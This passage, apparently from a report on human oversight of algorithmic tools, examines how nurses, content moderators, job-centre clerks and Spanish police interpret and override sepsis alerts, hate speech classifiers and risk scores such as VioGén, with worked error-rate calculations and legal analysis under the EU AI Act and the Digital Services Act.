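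### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018, before the FDA had issued final guidance, Epic released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model alerted staff when a patient's score passed a threshold.

Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset of each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that it had in essence learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A nurse who did not know this might take an alert as independent support for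 a doctor's suspicion, even though the doctor's own prescription had helped trigger it.

Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published their test of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. The researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

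The model's "area under the curve" was 63%, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model sent alerts for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

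Epic disputed the study. Singh has said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. But the dispute shows a problem with basing independent review on a developer's own disclosures. A careful nurse who read Epic's information sheet would have trusted the model more than the Michigan data justified.

### What an alert is worth

The published figures allow a rough calculation of what an alert should have meant to a nurse. The table below assumes 1,000 hospital stays, 180 of them with alerts. It also assumes that 12% of the alerts were right and that the model found a third of all cases.

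| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Chance of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 12% |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 5% |
| All patients | 66 | 934 | 7% |

An alert gave staff some information, since it raised the estimated chance of sepsis from 7% to 12%, but the absence of an alert gave them very little. A nurse who relaxed because there was no alert would have been making a mistake, and experience on the ward might never correct it, because the shift would usually be uneventful either way.

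The nurse also has to combine the alert with what is visible at the bedside. Suppose the patient shows reassuring signs that are four times as common in people without sepsis as in people with it. If 12% of alerts are right, these signs lower the chance of sepsis to about 3%. If 50% are right, they lower it to 20%. Further tests might be needless at 3% and urgent at 20%. A nurse who doesn't know what share of alerts are right cannot tell which figure applies, however well they know the patient.

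A good area under the curve does not supply the missing number. In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which each hospital system can tune to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 82% to 92%, and it outperformed the first version in all four systems. For comparison, the researchers set each health system's threshold to flag 60% of sepsis cases.

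| Health system | Threshold score | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

Most alerts were still false because sepsis is uncommon. About 41 in every 1,000 patients in the Michigan analysis had it. The model flagged 25 of those 41, but also 163 (17%) of the 959 patients without sepsis.

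The last two columns differ because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times. There is therefore more than one correct way to calculate the share of alerts that are right. A doctor deciding whom to put on a watchlist needs the share of patients, while a nurse deciding whether to interrupt other work needs the number of alerts per case. The share also depends on the hospital. With these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a nurse who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what the score means.

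Even the 60% figure overstates the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model flagged about 42% of the total. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

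Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second.

### Too many alarms

People with alert fatigue respond less to alarms because they have been exposed to many, most of them false. This reaction is partly reasonable. At Michigan, a nurse who assumed that no alert would be followed by sepsis within 12 hours would have been right 97% of the time, but would have missed every case that the model found. Staff can learn carelessness, in Sterz and colleagues' terms, from a system that is usually wrong as well as one that is usually right.

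Wong and colleagues measured the number of alerts but not how staff responded to them, so their study shows conditions for alert fatigue but not whether it occurred. They calculate that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts. This would not make the remaining alerts more accurate, and they also recommend adding a team discussion or a bedside check by a nurse.

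Such checks also take time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Mitchell describes a policy that requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions. The formula for the final error rate includes only errors in the cases under review, so it omits harm to patients who wait.

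### Nurses who disagreed with an alert

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, realised that the woman's kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs, and refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not comment on the case, but told Scientific American that AI supports its teams' judgment and does not supersede it.

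The woman may well have had sepsis, so this account does not show that the alert was wrong. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol called for after the alert. Hart knew enough about the patient to see the danger, and knowing more about the model would not have helped much. Hart also needed the power to refuse, which in practice depended on a doctor standing nearby.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, doubted an alert that flagged her patient for sepsis because she believed the system hadn't taken his leukaemia into account. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review article retelling a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, she understood that overriding the alert required a doctor's approval and that a wrong override could lead to discipline. "I can't know why," Beebe said of such alerts. "I just have to do it." She drew the patient's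 blood despite the risk of infection, and the test came back negative.

UC Davis described its rules differently, saying that it recommends the blood test but does not require it, and that nurses face discipline for an override only if it is "blatantly against standards of care". Either Beebe had misunderstood what an override would do, or the rules on the ward were stricter than the official ones. In either case, a nurse would have less power to correct the system than the hospital believed.

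One negative result does not prove that Beebe should have skipped the test. If 12% of alerts were right, seven or eight negative results would be expected for each positive one, and testing might still be worthwhile. Beebe could not judge whether it was, because nobody had explained the alert.

The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the system, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue, and the nurses judged for themselves which prompts were wrong, so the survey is weak evidence about the systems' errors. It is better evidence of whether nurses think they are allowed to override the systems, which affects whether they try to correct an error.

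These accounts show a gap in the American rule. Criterion 4 concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to review. A hospital can buy software that meets this criterion and then require nurses to act on every recommendation. The software would still be exempt on the ground that nurses can judge its recommendations independently, even though the hospital doesn't let them act on that judgment.

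Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the *Journal* that newer nurses often have the opposite problem and trust the algorithm over their own observations. Several clinicians warned that penalties for overriding the algorithm would increase this reliance.

### Warning systems with better results

The most favourable evidence comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. In studies published in 2022, about 2,000 clinicians at five sites used it over two years in about 760,000 patient encounters, and just over 17,000 of the patients developed sepsis. The studies suggest that TREWS led to earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths, according to Scientific American.

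The main analysis of deaths compared sepsis patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer. The first group was more likely to survive, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest for patients who were easier to diagnose and treat, so some of the difference may not be due to the system. The analysis supports prompt action on correct alerts, but it cannot show how well clinicians recognised false ones because it included only patients who had sepsis.

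TREWS may also have done better because it was a better model. Wong and colleagues note that its reported accuracy is generally higher than that of Epic's second version. They also cite a randomised trial of an emergency department warning system that alerted pharmacists as well as doctors, to get antibiotics to patients sooner. Involving a pharmacist gives someone else a defined role, so the response does not depend on one busy nurse understanding the model.

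Other designs reduce the number of alerts that staff must judge. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a sepsis model at UC San Diego that sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern with higher confidence. If this worked reliably, nurses would not receive alerts like the one Beebe complained about for the patient with leukaemia.

Local testing can also lead a hospital to reject a system. UC Davis tried a chest sensor called BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit for about a year, alongside its existing monitors. Beebe found the alerts vague and said nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients much sooner than the device did. The hospital concluded that the alerts offered no clear advantage and stopped using the device.

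## Content moderators reviewing what software has flagged

Content moderators decide whether posts break an online platform's rules. Software selects many of these posts, so moderators in effect oversee a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech". They often have only the post itself and less than half a minute to judge it, whereas a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient. The little evidence on professional moderators suggests that they do not simply follow the software. There is almost no evidence on how well they understand it, and their best-documented mistakes seem to have had causes other than misunderstanding the software, such as unclear rules.

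### From score to appeal

A classifier typically gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform sets thresholds that determine what happens next. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which the platform immediately removes posts that the classifier flags with high confidence, and trained reviewers judge the other suspected violations, including posts that users have reported.

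Other platforms publish some comments before a moderator checks them. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes the comment sections of the news site AOL, where software from the company OpenWeb either publishes a comment and sends it to a moderator for checking, or holds it until a moderator approves it.

The confidence threshold for human review determines which errors a reviewer can catch. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) includes a model that was right in 69.5% of cases overall. In about half of the cases, its stated confidence was at least 80%, and it was right in 84.5% of those. It was therefore right in only about 55% of the rest, so sending those to reviewers would give them the cases where the model is wrong most often. But if the platform acted automatically on the confident cases, about 15% of those decisions would be wrong, and perhaps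 nobody would check them unless a user complained. Another model's confidence often failed to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so reviewing only its low-confidence cases could miss many of its errors.

Posts that need a human decision join a queue. Calabrese and colleagues studied 25 Snapchat moderators, who saw the text of each post, a notice that it had been reported as potentially harmful, and buttons for "violation" and "no violation". In some conditions they also saw an explanation. The screen didn't show a score or how often such reports were right. The moderators took 18 seconds per post on average, or about 200 posts an hour. Without an explanation, the fastest averaged about 7 seconds and the slowest 45.

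Even without a score, a moderator may be able to infer how the software classified a comment. If a comment on AOL is already public when it reaches the moderator, the software tentatively classified it as publishable. This helps only if the moderator knows how often such classifications are wrong.

Platforms either hire outside contractors to review flagged posts or rely on volunteers, according to *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024). Meta uses both outsourced moderators and internal staff with language, market and policy expertise. Outsourced moderators don't work for the company that sets the flagging threshold, so they may have no easy way to ask why the system keeps flagging a harmless phrase.

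Volunteer moderators can have more power over the software. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a classifier on a Reddit community. The classifier reported so many harmless comments that the moderators asked the researchers to shut it down. The moderators did not need to understand how the model worked to see that most of its errors were wasting their time.

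The last step is the appeal, in which a user asks the platform to reconsider its decision. Calabrese and colleagues note that moderators also handle appeals, so an appeal may go to someone with the same training, guidance and time limits as the first reviewer.

### How often a flagged post breaks the rules

A reviewer needs to know how often a flag is right. Platforms rarely make this easy to work out, but an audit of Twitter allows a rough estimate for hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022, before the platform became X. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. When the best publicly available models ranked the tweets, about half of the hateful ones fell in the top 3.2%.

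In 10,000 tweets, that means about 29 hateful ones, of which 14 or 15 would be among the 320 with the highest scores. A reviewer of those 320 would find about one hateful tweet in every 22. The share would be higher near the top of the list, and a platform's private models may do better. But a reviewer who assumed that a flagged tweet was probably hateful would be greatly overestimating the odds.

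In the audit, the models' most common false alarms were tweets that were rude or profane but did not attack a protected group, such as people of a particular religion. These made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by score. The models also flagged tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it. A moderator could use this information immediately by checking whether a flagged post targets a protected group and whether there is a sign that the words are the author's own.

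### What European law requires of reviewers

The AI Act's oversight duties probably do not cover most of this work. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not mention content moderation. It does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a classifier that flags threats does not have that purpose, even if it removes a candidate's speech. Platforms that use such a classifier still have the general duty to support AI literacy among their staff.

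Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A contractor that used AI to rate its moderators' speed and accuracy would therefore generally have to assign competent, trained people to oversee the rating system. It would have no equivalent duty under the Act for the moderators who oversee a hate speech classifier.

The more important law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms in the EU. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain after a platform removes their post or refuses to remove one they reported. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

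This protects users only if they complain. The platform can still initially remove the post automatically if it gives the user reasons and discloses its use of automation. The Act also does not define "appropriately qualified", so a platform could plausibly read it as requiring knowledge of its rules and the user's language, but not of the classifier. Supervision may also require less than a fresh human decision on every complaint. If staff approved a model's draft replies in bulk, a regulator would have to decide whether that counted as supervision.

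Article 42 adds reporting duties for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language and describe the moderators' qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support. They must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy for each language. Platforms must therefore tell the public something about how often their tools are wrong, but the law does not specifically require them to tell their moderators.

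A tool's published average accuracy may not help a moderator much, because a tool that is accurate overall can still raise mostly false flags, as the newer sepsis model did. Staff qualifications also don't show how many wrong flags the staff reject.

### Forty-five flags on one speech

In May 2023, a small news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute Facebook video of a politician addressing parliament in Urdu. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the politician said that conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". He compared this to a supposed ancient Egyptian practice of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding, and included himself among those responsible for the country's problems.

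The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes how Meta reviewed one post. The Board is funded by Meta and can review and overrule its moderation decisions. Between June and September 2023, Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times as a possible violation and sent reports for review. Ordinary reviewers looked at only two of the reports. The first reviewer found no violation, and the second found that the post broke the rule against inciting violence.

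The post stayed up because the outlet's account belonged to Meta's "cross-check" programme, which gives some accounts an extra review. Meta's policy and subject experts then decided that the post was allowed. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed in April 2024. The Board found that the outlet was reporting the speech to inform people and that the call for hangings was political exaggeration.

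The ordinary reviewers added very little, since one was right and the other wrong, and neither decision settled the case. The experts added context by considering the whole speech, the outlet's neutral caption and the political crisis in Pakistan. Meta told the Board that its expert teams consider context in more detail than ordinary reviewers do. But the post stayed up until it reached them because of whose account it was. An ordinary user who posted the same video might have had it removed after the second review.

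The Board did not change the outcome, and its decision came two months after the election that made the speech important, but it did explain publicly why the post was allowed. It had also already improved the rule through a recommendation in another case. When the outlet posted the video, the exception for raising awareness appeared only in Meta's internal guidance. Meta added it to the public rules in December 2023, following that recommendation.

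#### Why repeated flags are a problem

Forty-five flags may be the same mistake repeated. If similar software scores the same video 45 times, the later flags add little evidence to the first. A reviewer who saw the total without knowing this could easily become too suspicious. The Board's account does not establish whether either reviewer saw the total.

Repeated flags can also lead to wrongful removals even when reviewers are careful. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a violation, their mistakes are independent, and a single such finding removes the post. The chance of a wrongful removal is almost 10% after two reviews and 90% after 45. A platform can avoid this by closing the case once a reviewer has cleared the post, or by requiring a second opinion before removal. Either change would help much more than better training for individual reviewers.

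#### When the experts disagree with the ordinary reviewers

Escalation to experts does not always correct a mistake. In another case from Pakistan, 67 users reported a documentary about child abuse, and Meta's automated and ordinary human reviews found no violation. A separate system then flagged the post as likely to go viral. Internal staff reviewed it, and Meta's policy team removed it for showing identifiable child victims. The Oversight Board overturned the decision, although a minority of its members would have upheld the removal.

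The ordinary reviewers had therefore reached the outcome the Board preferred, but they may not have done so by applying the rules correctly. The Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) explains that the policy had no exception for raising awareness, and that only Meta's expert teams could apply the general exception for newsworthy content. Meta took 18 months to make its final decision, by which time people had viewed the post 21.8 million times.

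### Experiments with moderators and other reviewers

#### Snapchat moderators and wrong explanations

The experiment by Calabrese and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of whether professionals can resist a classifier's mistakes. Each of the 25 moderators judged 2,400 posts, a third shown by themselves, a third with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with specific words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of an insult. In each condition, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation.

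The explanations did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy, even on harmless posts or on hateful posts with wrong explanations. That is a much better result than in radiology, where accuracy fell sharply after wrong suggestions. With 80 harmless posts per moderator in each condition, a drop that large would probably have shown up.

The moderators may have resisted because they already knew the policy well and could check the explanation against a short text. They also made little use of the general explanations, which 80% looked at only when in doubt and 12% ignored. The highlighted words were more popular and saved 1.3 seconds per post.

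Every post in the experiment came with a notice that it had been reported, so the researchers could not tell whether the flag itself influenced the moderators. Nine in ten posts broke a rule, compared with the one in 22 estimated above for highly ranked tweets. Moderators who are used to finding violations in nearly every flagged post may behave differently from those who rarely find any. The researchers also used crowdworkers' labels as the correct answers, although platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as the standard.

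#### Professionals, software and users on the same comments

For each of ten real comments from AOL, Barnoy compared the software's initial decision, a paid moderator's final decision, and the opinions of up to 863 registered users, who made 8,588 decisions in total. OpenWeb selected the comments, with advice from researchers, as typical examples of five problems, including violence, hate speech and the exposure of private information.

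| | Moderator published | Moderator blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Software published, pending review | 4 | 3 |
| Software held for approval | 1 | 2 |

The moderators disagreed with the software's initial decision on four of the ten comments, so they were not simply approving its decisions. These four included both hate speech comments, where the moderators were once in favor of publishing and once against. Users chose to publish about two-thirds of the time and agreed with the software more often (65%) than with the moderators (54%).

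The four disagreements cannot be counted as errors caught, because "publish and check" is an instruction about what to do first and does not mean that the software judged the comment acceptable. There is also no independent correct answer. Many users who wanted to publish a comment agreed that it was toxic but thought it was not bad enough to remove. Barnoy argues that professional moderators should not count as a neutral standard either, because their decisions reflect the company's policies and its attitude to risk. The study covers only ten comments and uses data that the company collected itself, so it gives no reliable rate of disagreement.

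#### A bare prediction or an explained signal

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, tested what kind of help people can use. They asked 232 online participants to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of all the human annotators. Participants always saw a recommendation from one demographic group of these annotators, and for some conversations they also saw one of three kinds of help.

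| Additional help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| A model's bare prediction | 48.2% |
| Signals in the text, chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Signals in the text that the recommendation had probably missed | 60.9% |

The prediction alone did not help participants, although in theory it contained the most useful information. Participants who saw only a label had no way to tell when to believe it. The signals in the last row pointed to something in the conversation that participants could check themselves, which fits the Snapchat moderators' preference for highlighted words over general descriptions.

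With an accuracy of 60.9%, participants were still wrong almost four times in ten. They were not moderators, and the recommendation came from people instead of a classifier. The experiment therefore supports a way of presenting information but does not measure how well moderators catch a classifier's errors.

#### Letting people decide where a model may act

In a 2022 experiment by Lai and colleagues, people wrote rules in advance for when a model could act alone, instead of reviewing each decision. A rule might allow the model to report only comments that contained a particular word. Half of the 240 crowdworkers worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind on which the model had been trained, and half with Reddit comments, on which it was much less accurate.

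On both sites, the model's reports were correct more often with these rules than without them. On Wikipedia, the combination also beat simple rules that reported every comment containing a chosen word. It did not do so on Reddit, because the model was too weak.

Showing people how the model worked sometimes made their rules worse. For Reddit comments, the rules from people who saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model were less precise than those from people who saw only the model's predictions. The list did not show whether the model was right to rely on those words. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, the list may have led people to choose a common swear word that often appears in harmless Reddit comments.

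The model is now old, and participants spent only about ten minutes writing rules. But rules make better use of an overseer's knowledge than a review queue does. A moderator who discovers that a classifier misclassifies quotations can write a rule that stops it from acting alone on any post containing one, instead of correcting posts one at a time.

### How many reviewers hate speech would need

Even a moderator who understands the classifier perfectly cannot correct a decision on a post that nobody reviews. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later. These tweets were removed only slightly more often than others, and violent hate speech was removed about as often as the rest.

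The researchers then simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and people decide which to remove. The ranking also depended on how much attention each tweet was getting. They assumed that each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour and three moderators judged every tweet. They based staffing on the numbers the company reported under the DSA in 2023, adjusted for the share of moderators' work that concerned hate speech.

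With that staffing, moderation would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. The results were far better in English, French and German than in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, which the researchers describe as effectively unmoderated. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate speech would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English alone and 7.9% for all eight languages.

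The simulation's assumption about speed is cautious. If three people review each tweet, and each reads 100 an hour, they get through about 270 tweets per person in an eight-hour day. With one reviewer per tweet, working at the Snapchat moderators' pace, the figure would be about 1,600. But the simulation estimates only how many people a platform needs to review the right posts, and assumes that they act correctly on the hateful tweets they see. The native speakers who labelled the tweets agreed with each other only moderately, despite detailed guidelines, so real moderators would probably miss some hate speech and remove some harmless tweets.

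### Appeals as an outside check

Appeals give outsiders some evidence of how often platforms make mistakes. Under Article 21 of the DSA, users can take a dispute to a certified independent body, although its decisions do not bind the platform. One such body is the Ireland-based Appeals Centre Europe. According to its first transparency report, published in September 2025, users won more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions.

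The Centre's three-quarters figure is not the platforms' overall error rate, because it includes cases the Centre decided for the user by default when a platform did not provide the disputed post. Users who believe they have been treated unfairly are also more likely to appeal.

This selection can make the reversal rate much higher than the error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 5% of them. If 10% of the users with a wrongful removal appeal, and 1% of the others do, the platform receives 5,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones. Perfect appeal reviewers would reverse 34% of the appealed decisions, almost seven times the error rate. A low reversal rate can also mislead, because appeal reviewers who follow the same unclear guidance may repeat the original mistake.

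Reversal rates also show little about who made the mistake. A reversed decision may have come from the classifier alone, from a moderator who followed it, or from a moderator who rejected a correct output. Wrongful removals are also easier to see in appeals than harmful posts that nobody reported. The Twitter audit could count these unreported posts because it started from a representative sample of tweets.

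The appeal process can prevent reviewers from correcting an error. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. A reviewer handling such an appeal might understand the classifier well and still not learn that the post was a joke between friends.

Successful appeals may also fail to correct the system. Meta once added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a database of banned images, so its software flagged every copy for removal. According to thevergetoday's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Yet Meta kept the cartoon in the database, and the software kept flagging it, until the Oversight Board took up the case. If the appeal reviewers thought that restoring a post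 also corrected the database, they misunderstood the effect of their decisions.

### Which errors come from misunderstanding the classifier

Unclear policy is the best-documented cause of moderators' mistakes. In a case about a news report on the Taliban, two reviewers wrongly found a violation. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta's rules and internal guidance were unclear about how its ban on praising such groups applied to news reporting. Knowing the classifier's error rate would not have made the rule clearer to a reviewer. Meta told the Board that it could not explain the two decisions because moderators do not have to record their reasons beyond classifying the content. Without such records, a platform cannot tell whether a moderator misread the rule, the post or the flag.

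Moderators also often struggle with language and culture. The Snapchat moderators said that slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context were the most common reasons they were unsure in their regular work. In the documentary case, the Board questioned whether Meta had enough resources for Urdu videos. Classifiers also perform worse in some languages, so the moderators who receive the least reliable flags may also have the least support.

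Time pressure is a plausible cause, but none of these experiments varied how much time moderators had. The Pakistani speech is weak evidence for it, since the experts had both more time and more knowledge than the ordinary reviewers. Still, 18 seconds is clearly too little for a ten-minute video, because the reviewer would see only 3% of the speech.

Some disagreement would remain even with clear rules and plenty of time. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, report that Reddit moderators in two earlier studies disagreed with each other on 13% and 23% of comments. In 26% to 28% of cases, the moderators' judgments differed from what had actually happened to the comments. A similar rate of disagreement with a classifier would therefore not show that moderators had misunderstood it.

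Having several people review the same comment can reduce errors. If three reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of error, a majority of them will be wrong about 10% of the time. Koshy and colleagues built a system that predicts which comments moderators will disagree about and sends only those to a panel. On one large set of comments, this was almost as consistent as sending every comment to a panel, but it used panels for only a third of them. But panel members can share a misunderstanding, such as a belief that 45 flags are 45 separate pieces of evidence, just as two checkers can be misled by the same face match.

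There is very little direct evidence of such misunderstandings. In the clearest example, the list of influential words seems to have misled crowdworkers, who were not moderators. Calabrese and colleagues say that published research with real moderators is scarce and that platforms do not release data on moderators' performance. Their experiment measured moderators' speed and accuracy, but not what they believed about the system. To test whether knowing the system better helps, a platform could explain the classifier's weak spots to half of its moderators and insert some wrong flags.

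## Public caseworkers and risk scores

Public agencies usually record both the software's score and the decision staff then made, so researchers can at least count how often the two differ. In Polish job centres and Spanish police stations, staff almost always left the software's result unchanged. At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff often departed from the score, and did so more often when it was wrong. They knew little about how the software worked, but they could check each family's records themselves.

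### Three profiles for the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the program ranked people by their "employment potential". A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. According to the German research institute HIIG, the questions sounded open but had fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers.

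The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling excluded many people from employment programmes and that they had no right to appeal. That left the clerk as the main safeguard against a wrong profile, but HIIG reports that the system confused both clerks and the people they interviewed.

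Commentators often say that clerks changed under 1% of profiles. The clerks may have been rubber-stamping them, but such a low rate would also be reasonable if the profiles were nearly always right.

The override rate becomes informative once someone knows how often the system errs. A reviewer can correct a wrong output only by changing it, so reviewers cannot catch more errors than they make overrides:

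catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ system error rate

Suppose clerks change 100 of 10,000 profiles. If the software got 100 wrong, the clerks may have caught every error. If it got 1,000 wrong, they caught at most 10% of the errors, and fewer if some of their changes were mistakes.

The error rate in Poland is hard to establish because no test can show which profile someone should have had. The override count could also be misleadingly low, because a clerk who expected an unfair result could have picked a different answer from the list, which would not be recorded as an override. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 job centres, recommended giving unemployed people a right to appeal. Appeals would have revealed at least some of the profiles that people thought were wrong.

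### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 questions, and the software rates the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women with high scores may get police patrols or a place in a shelter, while those with low scores mainly get follow-up calls.

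A New York Times investigation, published in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), reports that police are trained to overrule the risk score when the evidence calls for it, but officials said officers accept it about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, gives the same figure from a 2014 study. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had no access to the system's data and relied on public records and interviews.

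#### What an override costs

Officers can raise a score but cannot lower it, according to Eticas. This makes sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is much worse than protecting one who is safe. But it also means overrides can only add work. An officer who raises a case from low to high has to reassess it within 7 days instead of 60, and the police have to provide more protection.

Many officers have little time to spare. In the province of Seville, about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers have training in gender violence and that some of those without it follow the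 software blindly.

#### What "low risk" means

The category names could easily mislead an officer. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14%, or about one in seven, of those it rated at low risk reported being harmed again. Eticas also found that the developers of an earlier version set the thresholds partly to match the resources available for protection. A woman in serious danger could therefore receive a low score because other women needed the available officers more.

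These figures allow a rough estimate of what the overrides could have achieved. Of 1,000 women with a low score, about 140 would report further harm. If officers raised 5% of these scores, and all 50 belonged to women who were later harmed, they would still have identified only 36% of the women who were harmed. The real rate of overrides for low scores may differ from 5%. An attack also does not prove that a low score was wrong, since a low score implies that about one woman in seven will report further harm.

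VioGén's risk scores contained useful information, even though most of the women whose deaths were reviewed had low ones. In a judicial review of 98 women killed by a partner or former partner after an assessment, VioGén had scored 55 at negligible or low risk, but 83% of active cases in 2024 were in those two categories. Women with higher scores made up 17% of active cases and 44% of the deaths, so their risk of being killed was roughly four times that of women with lower scores. The true difference was probably larger, because higher scores were rarer in earlier years and women who received them also received more protection.

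The ministry says that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. It credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. The drop is encouraging, but there was no comparison group without the system, and other policies changed over the same period.

#### When the officer and the software share a gap

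Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid in January 2022, after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén gave her a low risk score, and the police accepted it. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The police had noted in their report that Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbours had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they told the Times that the police never interviewed them.

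The officer who reviews a VioGén score is often the person who entered the answers behind it. If a frightened woman leaves something out, neither the officer nor the software has that information. Knowing how VioGén weights each answer would not reveal what she left out, but an officer who knew how heavily it relies on one interview might talk to the neighbours. A woman whom the Times calls Luz repeatedly received low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her score rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

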